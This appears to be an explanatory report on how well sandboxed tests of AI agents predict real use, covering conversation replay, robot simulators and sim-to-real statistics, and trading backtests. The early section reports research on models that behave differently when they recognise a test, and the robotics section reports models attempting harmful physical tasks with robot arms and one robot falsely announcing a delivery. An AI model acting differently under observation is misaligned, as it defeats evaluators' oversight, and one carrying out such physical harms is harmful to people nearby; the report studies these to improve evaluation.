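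Replaying old conversations gives good evidence about how often fairly common misbehaviour will occur in familiar kinds of use. It can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and old conversations don't contain the situations that new tools will create. It also usually generates a single response, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Outsiders don't have access to the conversations, but they can do a rough independent check with a public collection called WildChat. When OpenAI used WildChat instead of its own data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

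### Changing the model's sense of being tested

The other approach keeps the artificial test and alters the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In this type of set-up, the model adds notes about data types to its Python code during tests and leaves them out in deployment. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

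They could tell this had worked because they had put the difference there themselves. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model would act if it suspected nothing, so there is no correct result to check against. The adjustment may also change more than the model's suspicion. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which the adjustment changed how readily models complied with harmful requests, and argues for distinguishing between whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so, and whether it acts on it.

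If misbehaviour rises sharply when researchers suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they have good reason to distrust the original low score. If nothing changes, they learn less, because the adjustment may have missed whatever the model was using to recognise the test. Neither result shows how often the model would misbehave in real use, since the tasks are still artificial. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

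A developer could check the adjustment on replayed conversations. They would add obvious signs of testing to some of them, see whether the model's behaviour changed, and then see whether the adjustment restored its original behaviour.

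## Robots: from simulation to hardware

A robot simulation only approximates physical objects such as a table, a gripper or a tomato, whether it uses equations or, more recently, generated video. Researchers can copy a website or an office network more closely because the original is itself software.

People draw two different kinds of conclusions about robots from sandboxed results. Some use a language model's scores on text and code to predict how well it would control a robot. Others use a control program's score in a simulator to predict its score on hardware. Evidence for one kind of prediction does little to support the other. A model can write excellent code but be unable to steer an arm, and a program that steers a simulated arm very well can still drop real cups.

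### From text and code to a moving robot

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to deliver butter. The robot has a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The model chooses one action at a time, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message. Ordinary navigation software then carries out the action. The test therefore measures planning and common sense but not dexterity.

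The robot has six tasks. The first five are to find the packages near the entrance, work out which one contains butter, notice that the recipient has left their usual place, wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter, and plan a route in stretches of at most four metres. The sixth is to complete a whole delivery within 15 minutes. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also did the tasks through a web interface with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

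The people succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5. The top two models differ by only one run in 30, so the order of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the people is far too large to be due to chance. All three people noticed that the recipient had moved, but no model ever detected it. The robot running Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter.

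Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues think it was lucky, because the models kept aiming straight through walls and repeated failures happened to nudge the robot around the corner. Training a model specifically for robots didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for reasoning about physical space, scored 27%. These models are all from 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones.

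Writing software for a robot is much closer to what language models already do well. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong claims online and was stuck for so long that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

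In August 2025, Anthropic had two human teams carry out tasks with a robot, one with Claude and one without. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone because it couldn't get past connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

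The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but without enough control. Bringing the ball back requires seeing where it rolled after each nudge and correcting immediately, which people did quite well with a hand-held controller. The comparison also makes the model look a little better than it should, because the people were beginners. A colleague with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball.

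### Models that steer the arm themselves

Until recently, general language models were very poor at direct control, where the model specifies each gripper position. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports Anthropic's results from July 2026 on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated arm. The best general model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for MolmoAct, a model built for robots.

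This changed with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tests whether models can use real robot arms to put a block into a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of trials and Astra in 95%. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports 19 of 20 for Astra and 8 of 20 for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 trials. A conclusion drawn in July that general models can't steer a robot arm would therefore have been wrong about the easy task by September, but still largely right about the harder one.

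The harness also affects results on hardware. Without changing the model, Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust the arm's speed and to send several commands without waiting for a new response each time. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Astra then stood three bottles upright in ten of ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

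A language model's refusals may carry over to hardware less well than its skills. In September, Robocurve asked models in plain words to do five dangerous things with real robot arms, such as pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 of 100 trials and completed it in 60. Fable 5.1 refused in 20 of 100 trials, all of them requests to stab a baby doll. In Leong's *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (2026), Robocurve's co-founder says such models consistently refuse harmful requests in chat.

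That contrast is worrying, but the arm may not be the only cause. A model may respond differently to a doll than to a baby, and it may treat a laboratory bottle labelled "bleach" as a prop. A fairer comparison would show the model the same scene and request in both cases, and connect the arm in only one.

### Where simulators go wrong

In robotics, a *policy* is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which are fairly small language models trained further on recordings of robots. Developers would like to test them in simulators because real trials are slow, and someone usually has to put everything back after each one. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a company that needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. At that pace, it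 would take almost three days to run the 300 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1%, and four weeks to show a rate below one in a thousand.

A simulator resets instantly and can run many trials at once, but it gets some things wrong:

- **Contact.** When a gripper closes on a tomato, the simulator has to calculate where the fingers touch it and whether it slips. A small error can decide whether the grasp holds.
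- **Friction and mass.** Somebody has to choose these values for every object and surface. Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost any floor until it met one very rough carpet and tripped.
- **Lighting and texture.** A policy trained on photographs may fail on rendered images just because they look unfamiliar.
- **Delay.** *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tests agents on 42 simulated tasks and pauses the simulation while the agent reasons. On hardware, Astra stops for seconds at a time before its next movement. A block on a table will wait for it, but a rolling ball won't.

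Those 42 tasks come from *RoboDojo* (2026). It also has 18 tasks for real robots, partly to expose policies to noisy sensors and to motors that don't move exactly as commanded. Hardware also wears out and heats up. In Robocurve's test of dangerous requests, 25 of the 300 trials ended because an arm overheated.

A policy can also do worse in simulation than on a real robot if it misreads the simulated images or the simulated objects slip too easily. Some failures in simulation are therefore hard to interpret. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. The models may well be bad at grasping, but grasping depends on contact, which simulators handle poorly. This makes the laundry result weaker evidence about a real robot than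 the navigation result.

### Why ranking is easier than predicting a success rate

A developer who only wants to choose the best of five policies can use a fairly inaccurate simulator. If it lowers every policy's success rate by 20 points, the ranking is still correct. The ranking changes only if the simulator lowers a better policy's rate more than a worse one's, and the extra reduction exceeds the real difference between them. That can easily happen when two policies are almost equally good, but then choosing the wrong one makes little difference to performance.

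Researchers measure agreement between two orders with a *rank correlation*. The usual one is Spearman's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of policies and *d* is the difference between a policy's rank in the simulator and in reality. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five policies rank E, C, A, D, B in reality and E, D, C, A, B in the simulator. The simulator places D two ranks too high and C and A each one rank too low, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

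Rank correlation counts every swap of neighbours equally, whether the two policies' real success rates are nearly equal or far apart. *Mean Maximum Rank Violation* (MMRV) accounts for the size of the mistake. Each policy's score is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these scores over all the policies.

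Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 65% and 30% of the time on real robots. If the simulator swaps the top two in its ranking, the violations are 5, 5 and 0 points, and MMRV is 3.3 points. If it swaps the bottom two, the violations are 0, 35 and 35 points, and MMRV is 23.3 points. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second error could lead someone to choose a much worse policy.

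The best-known simulator built to pass such a test is SIMPLER, from 2024. Its developers edited the simulated scenes to look like photographs of the real ones and adjusted the simulated robot to move like the real one. Policies ranked in much the same order in SIMPLER as in real trials, even though its physics was still imperfect.

SIMPLER did less well in a broader comparison two years later. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on real arms, and varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The average rank correlation with real-arm results was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. SIMPLER's MMRV was about 13 points, compared with 3 for REALM.

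The averages combine very different results for different kinds of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the researchers changed the wording of instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the appearance of the scene. A developer therefore has to specify which kinds of change a simulator is reliable for. REALM also came closest to showing which changes hurt the policies most. It was the only one of the three to reproduce the pattern on the real arms, where unfamiliar objects did the most damage and new layouts came next.

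REALM's lead over SIMPLER is plausible but far from certain, because these comparisons cover only five policies. A simulator that ranked five policies at random would reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The ranking from real runs is also uncertain, since each combination of policy, task and type of change had only five.

The researchers also gave each policy a little extra training in REALM before testing it there. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, presumably because the policies no longer failed just because the simulator was unfamiliar. Too much of this training can spoil the test, since a policy may learn fixed movements that hide how well it handles new situations.

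A correct ranking also holds only for the mix of tasks tested. Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. It did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that need precision. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have ranked first. A factory that only inserts tubes into racks should therefore give more weight to the precision results.

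### Simulators that learn from video

A newer kind of simulator uses a video model, trained on recordings of a robot, instead of physics equations that someone has to tune. The model generates the next picture from the current one and the robot's next movement. The policy uses that picture to choose another movement, and the loop repeats. Mistakes such as disappearing objects can build up because each picture is based on earlier generated ones.

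*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared such a simulator with RoboArena, a ranking for which a network of evaluators compares policies in pairs on real robot arms of the same type. Jeon and colleagues took the first camera images from RoboArena's trials and let eight policies continue from there in generated video. A separate AI model scored the resulting 4,186 videos from 0 to 5. This model checked the wrist camera's view for generation errors and judged progress from the other cameras, so that a policy could get credit for what it had done before an object vanished.

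The rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.970, about what swapping two adjacent places in the ranking would produce. Repeating the whole comparison took about 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip and required no robots or people to reset them.

Jeon and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 0.989. This measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a rising straight line, even if the scores themselves differ. If every simulated success rate were exactly half the real one, the correlation would still be 1. With eight policies already tested on hardware, a developer could use the line to estimate a ninth policy's real score from its simulated one, but only if the ninth policy fails in the same ways as the other eight.

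The result is also easier to obtain if the policies differ a lot. Picking the better of two versions of one policy is harder, and developers often have to do it. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested this case among others by comparing policies at different stages of training. They report a strong correlation between results on a real two-armed robot and in a learned simulator. Their tasks included routing a rope and sweeping up piles of small objects, which are hard to describe with equations. The simulator stays stable for more than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

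Learned simulators still depend on real robots. Both groups trained theirs on recordings of real robot arms, and Jeon and colleagues started every run from a photograph of a scene someone had physically set up. The simulators make it easy to test another policy in familiar surroundings, but relying on them is much riskier for a room unlike any in the recordings.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

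A company can't tell from a ranking whether its robot drops one cup in ten or one in a hundred. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, SureSim, that estimates the actual rate from many simulated trials and a few real ones.

SureSim applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023 for correcting many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. For example, an astronomer might have software label thousands of galaxies as spiral or not, have people label a small random sample, and use the software's errors on that sample to correct its count of spirals. SureSim uses a simulator in place of the software and real trials in place of the human labels.

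1. Decide which cases the result should cover. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, at several starting positions on a table.
2. Build a simulated twin of each case. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photo, scaled it to the right size, and matched the positions of the robot and cameras.
3. Choose some cases at random and run a paired test on each, once on the real robot and once in the simulator.
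4. For each pair, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average of these differences is the correction term.
5. Run many more cases in the simulator alone, average their scores, and add the correction term.
6. Calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the correction term and the extra simulations.

In symbols, with *Y* for a real score, *f* for a simulated one, *n* pairs and *N* extra simulations:

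$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{extra}} f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} (Y - f)$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 5,000 extra simulations. On 50 paired cases, it succeeds 78% of the time in the simulator and 60% in reality. The simulator overestimates success on the pairs by 18 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. This is slightly higher than the 60% from the real trials because the policy's simulated success rate is slightly lower on the 50 paired cases than in the extra simulations.

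The main benefit of the correction is a narrower interval. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 74% by the usual approximation. Suppose the policy failed in reality on every case it failed in the simulator. The simulated and real results then differ in nine of the 50 pairs, and the interval for the corrected estimate runs from 51% to 73%.

But a simulator that is useless for predicting individual cases can produce the same averages. Suppose it fails to predict six of the real successes and wrongly predicts success in 15 other cases. On the pairs, the simulated success rate is still 78% and the real rate 60%, so the estimate is still 62%. However, the interval is now 45% to 79%, which is wider than with no simulator.

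### When simulation helps

The difference between these two cases comes from the variance, which measures how much a score varies from case to case. The variance of an average is the variance of a single score divided by the number of scores. For real trials alone, that is Var(*Y*)/*n*. For the corrected estimate it is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

Simulations are quick to run, so *N* can be large enough to make the last term negligible. Simulation then helps if Var(*Y* − *f*) is smaller than Var(*Y*), that is, if the gap between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. In the example, Var(*Y*) is 0.24, and Var(*Y* − *f*) is 0.15 with the good simulator and 0.39 with the bad one.

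The size of the simulator's average error doesn't appear in this condition. A simulator that is exactly 30 points too optimistic in every case would be ideal, because subtracting 30 would remove the whole error. What matters is whether the simulator does well and badly on the same cases as the real robot. Expanding the variance of the difference makes this precise:

$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(f) - 2r\,\sigma_Y\,\sigma_f$$

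Here *r* is the case-by-case correlation between real and simulated scores, and each σ is a standard deviation. If real and simulated scores vary equally, simulation helps only when *r* is above 0.5. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still have an *r* below 0.5, because a ranking depends on averages over many cases.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with two policies that pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. One was trained to move a single tomato, and the other, π0, is a more general model that they tuned on seven objects. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Each test used 60 paired cases.

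| Test | Correlation | Real score | Simulated score on the same cases | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.72 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

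The reduction in real trials is measured against the number that would give an equally narrow interval without a simulator. For the tomato policy, adding simulation cut the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Since width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, real testing alone would have needed about 82 trials to match the 60 combined with simulation.

The variances alone would suggest a larger saving, of nearly half for the tomato policy. Part of the difference is probably due to SureSim's more cautious interval, which is valid for small samples and assumes only that scores lie within known limits. The intervals in the worked example rely on an approximation that can fail with few trials.

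In the last row, the simulator was off by only about five points on average, but it saved no real trials. The real robot nearly always succeeded, so there was hardly any variation to predict, and the simulated failures didn't occur where the real ones did. Developers whose policy almost never fails are in this position, and they also need the most real trials to prove that it rarely fails.

Even the moderate correlations required steps to reduce the effects of chance. Badithela and colleagues ran the policy with the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, so that its built-in randomness wouldn't cause different movements. They also simulated each case from 20 slightly different positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the results, because a small shift can decide whether a grasp succeeds. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a real robot can succeed once and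 fail the next time from what looks like the same position.

### What more simulation can't fix

Extra simulations reduce only the uncertainty in the simulator's average, because the correction term is estimated from the paired cases. In the example with the good simulator, 5,000 extra simulations leave an uncertainty of about 10.7 points either way, and infinitely many would leave 10.6. Badithela and colleagues calculated the interval for π0 with up to 50,000 simulations by reusing their objects, and it stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. After that, only more real trials or a simulator that better predicts individual cases would narrow it.

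This limit is useful because a method whose interval kept shrinking would eventually give a narrow interval that missed the true average. Badithela and colleagues checked their own intervals by treating one simulator as "reality" and another, with different lighting, as the simulation, which let them measure the true average. They also tested another recent method of combining real and simulated trials, and its intervals became less reliable as they added simulations.

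The guarantee also requires the paired cases and the extra simulations to come from the same population, which is easy to get wrong. In the π0 test with four starting positions, the simulator's average score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones, which came from a public library of 3D models. Both figures are averages over 100 random draws, so the library's objects were probably harder to pick up. The corrected estimate is about 0.777, although π0 averaged 0.825 on the real objects. Which figure is better depends on whether the objects in the target setting are more like the paired toys or the library's objects. Badithela and colleagues would have preferred thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, but no such collection exists.

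The real trials also determine which conditions the interval applies to. If a company runs all 50 on one laboratory table, the interval applies only to that table, however many kitchens the company simulates. Those trials can't correct the simulator's errors on a rough carpet or in evening light, so for those cases the company has only the wide bounds that apply wherever coverage is missing. To get an interval for its customers' kitchens, it has to run the real trials in a sample of those kitchens, with someone there to put the cups back after each trial.

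## Finance: from backtests to live markets

Exchanges record their prices, so a researcher can test a trading agent by replaying a past market and having the agent make decisions as if that period were the present. Traders call this a *backtest*. Backtests are easier to repeat than robot tests because nothing physical has to be reset between runs. The result is also easy to measure, since nobody has to judge whether the agent made money. But an agent can make money in a backtest for reasons that won't help it in a live market.

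### How a backtest works

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes a set of backtests called rta-bench-1. It replays three periods of the US stock market: the rising market of 2026 (up to 11 November), the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agent starts with $100,000, and each run goes as follows:

1. After every fifth market close, software writes a prompt with the state of the market, the agent's holdings, and recent prices and news for 56 large US companies.
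2. The model replies once with its orders. It can hold up to ten stocks and can't borrow money or bet on falling prices.
3. The software carries out the orders at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs.
4. At the end, a program scores the recorded trades without calling the model again.

Wang tested six models from four companies, from a very small open model to mid-size commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study is a single-author preprint, but its software and price data are public.

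An agent with no skill can profit in a backtest if it sees news too early, remembers the period, holds stocks while the market rises, or gets lucky.

### News that arrives too early

Many backtests match headlines to prices by date. A headline published at 16:05 then appears beside that day's 16:00 closing price, so the strategy can buy at a price from before the news came out.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule of buying a stock for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a raised forecast, and betting against it after bad earnings or a lowered forecast. With headlines matched by date and trades made at the close, the rule earned 0.320% per trade in 2026. With each headline released at its publication time and trades made at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade.

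Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. When headlines were matched by date, the trades on these 178 earned 103 basis points each. Together they made more than the rule's entire profit, since the other trades lost about 15 basis points each on average.

The language-model agents gained much less from the same error. Wang let two models see the evening's headlines before deciding, and across 18 pairs of runs their total return changed by −1.4 percentage points (interval −4.4 to 1.9). Their orders still went through at the next morning's price, which already reflected the news. If they could have bought at the previous close, the affected decisions would have gained 0.53% over five days, though this could also be chance. Trading at the next opening price is therefore a good safeguard even when some timestamps are wrong.

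Researchers can also test a backtest for leaks. Wang's program picks a day, replaces every later price and headline with a random one, and rebuilds the earlier prompts. If a prompt changes, it contained information from the future. The program caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted, but only when it picked days on which the agent makes decisions. When it picked days at fixed points in the period instead, it missed all twelve one-day leaks in the 2026 runs.

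### Memory of the period

Correct timestamps don't help if the model's training data describes the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

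This memory didn't clearly improve the model's trading. Its forecasts were no better with the companies' real names than with aliases. Across 43 pairs of runs with several models, real names and dates raised the return by 1.3 points on average, but their main effect was to make the agents' returns move more with the market.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) found a larger effect in smaller models. Its method prompts a model to recall how a stock did on a given date, without giving it any data, and then reduces the influence of that memory on the model's trading decision. In backtests on 2010 to 2020, the method cut one model's average return by 67.1%. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, it hardly changed the results of the three larger models.

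This pattern suggests that part of the earlier profits came from memory. But part of the contrast is due to the method's design, which weakens its effect when a model's recall is less confident. The original backtests also ranked eleven models in much the same order as the 2025 results did (a correlation of 0.78, or 0.85 with the method). As with robot simulators, a backtest can inflate every score and still rank the models roughly correctly.

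The obvious remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training cutoff. For a new model, that leaves a few months of data at most.

### Market exposure and luck

An agent that keeps half its money in stocks and half in cash will lose about half as much as the market in a bad year, so its smaller loss doesn't show that it chose stocks well. In 2022, all six of Wang's models lost less than the S&P 500 on average because they held less stock.

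To separate exposure from skill, Wang compares an agent's daily returns with those of four simple portfolios, which economists call *factors*:

$$r_t - c_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *r* is the agent's return and *c* is the return on cash. *M* is the return of the whole market above cash, and *S*, *G* and *P* are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each β measures how strongly the agent's returns move with a factor, and ε is noise. The remainder, α or *alpha*, is the agent's excess return, which might come from choosing stocks well.

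None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error after about a year of trading is roughly 7 points, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, the four factors accounted for 78% of the return.

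Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where an agent without skill would rank at the 50th. Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to the agents' profits.

The choice of companies can also inflate an agent's results. Wang's 56 stocks are those of the largest companies in 2026, which nobody could have identified at the start of 2020. An equal investment in all of them would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

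Luck is the hardest source of error to remove because it affects even a perfect backtest. When only the random seed changed, two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. A leaderboard that runs each model once is therefore a poor guide to which one trades better.

These results come from fairly modest models that were given public information about very large companies once every five trading days. A stronger model with research tools or private data might do better.

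### Longer and cleaner backtests

Two other benchmarks make opposite trade-offs between testing over a long period and avoiding data the model may remember from training. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, which covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including some that were later delisted. The paper uses it to retest two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent.

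FinMem's developers reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both results still beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20.5%. But on randomly selected stocks over a longer period, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent gained 4.5%, while holding the stocks gained 6.7%.

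FinAgent did earn more than buying and holding on one other selection, made up of stocks that had recently risen (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but its *Sharpe ratio* was lower. This ratio is the average return above that of cash, divided by how much the returns vary, so a riskier strategy scores lower for the same average return. The models' training data probably covered most of these years. Any memory of them should have improved the results, so it is unlikely to explain why they were weak.

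StockBench tests agents on Dow Jones stocks from March to July 2025, after the models' training, so that they can't rely on memory of what happened. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reports that most agents failed to beat holding the stocks. Five months in one market is a small sample, but StockBench, FINSABER and rta-bench-1 have different weaknesses, and agents showed little or no advantage in all three. It's therefore fairly likely that the tested models couldn't beat the market by reading public prices and news. These results are much weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026.

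Developers often report far better results for their own systems. Nguyen and Pham list claimed gains of up to 405% over three years. They also show how easily such figures can change. FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss with a slightly different period and trading costs.

Most studies don't give readers enough information to judge their claims. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, and none fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, what trading cost, or how the developers had chosen their settings. Of the ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight tested for less than a year. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found that 47 of 80 trading systems reported transaction costs. A poorly documented result may still be right, but an investor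 has little reason to rely on it.

### A market that doesn't react

Even a backtest without any of these faults is static, like most sandboxes, because the agent's trades don't change the recorded prices. On a real exchange, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and other traders may respond, so the agent faces prices that aren't in the historical data.

Backtests can include a charge for this effect, called *market impact*. A common estimate, which Wang uses as part of the trading cost, is the square-root rule:

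$$\text{cost} = \text{daily volatility} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{size of the order}}{\text{daily trading volume}}}$$

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price movement. If it is 2% and the order makes up 1% of the day's volume, the cost is 2% × √0.01 = 0.2% of the order's value. For a stock with $100 million in daily trading, that is $2,000 on a $1 million order. An order four times as large costs 0.4%, or $16,000, which is eight times as much.

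A $10,000 order in a stock with $1 billion in daily trading would cost only about 63 cents in market impact by this rule. The same strategy could be profitable with $100,000 and lose money with $1 billion, because a profit of a few basis points per trade can't cover the impact of large orders.

The rule charges the agent for its own order, but the recorded prices then continue as if the order had never happened. Applying the rule to one agent at a time also understates the cost when many agents trade alike. Suppose 400 agents each want to buy 0.01% of a day's volume. A backtest of one agent estimates the cost at 0.02%. If all 400 buy at once, they buy 4% of the volume and the cost is 0.4%, twenty times as much. The cost of selling in a panic could be higher still, since there may be far fewer buyers than on the ordinary days used for the estimate.

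### Evidence of crowding

Agents sometimes crowd into the same trade. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading tournament that their company ran in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and a separate agent managed each one. All the agents used Qwen3-235B in the same harness, although users could write their own strategies.

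On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Portfolios also became more alike during the tournament, with the average overlap between two accounts rising from 30% to 47% of all the tokens held in either.

The agents could choose from only twelve tokens, so some crowding was inevitable. A stock market with thousands of companies would probably have less. The agents also weren't unanimous, since about 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying and others were selling.

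The harness can cause crowding too. In a second group of agents, each prompt listed the three tradable assets that had risen most. Agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had a similar market position but wasn't listed. Two agents with different models could make the same trade because their harness shows them the same three assets.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied how crowding could affect prices. They recorded how three models trade, then put hundreds of agents that decide in the same way into a simulated market. A crash of 9.2% deepened to 17.3% when the market included 400 agents that sell as prices fall. The figure depends on how the simulated market works and how large the agents are within it. But such agents might look sensible in separate backtests, because their sales would not affect the recorded price.

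Using several models may not solve the problem. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The issue is also becoming more practical, since the broker Robinhood reported that agents were trading more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026.

### Agents in live markets

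In live tests, models can't see news early or remember how the market moved, because it hasn't moved yet. LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena all let models trade on current prices and news, and LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days. Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Barton and colleagues note that Alpha Arena publishes profits and losses without data on the software around the models, which makes the results hard to explain.

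Some live tests use *paper trading*, in which an agent sees current prices but its orders exist only in a simulator, so the market still can't react to them. Even with real money, a $10,000 account is usually too small to reveal market impact.

Nguyen and Pham take Agent Market Arena as evidence that how developers organise agents affects profits more than which model they use. They call this finding only suggestive because the test covered few market conditions.

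Barton and colleagues provide much more detail about their own agents, which performed poorly. Users of DX Terminal Pro deposited 4,984 ETH, a cryptocurrency. Only 16.2% of accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its original value. Users withdrew 92% of the deposited ETH overall, so a few large winners or cautious large depositors presumably did far better than the typical user.

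The tournament's rules account for some of the losses. Every trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling a token fifteen times would halve an account even if prices never moved. The organisers also regularly eliminated the weakest token. The result is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform when trading large stocks at low cost.

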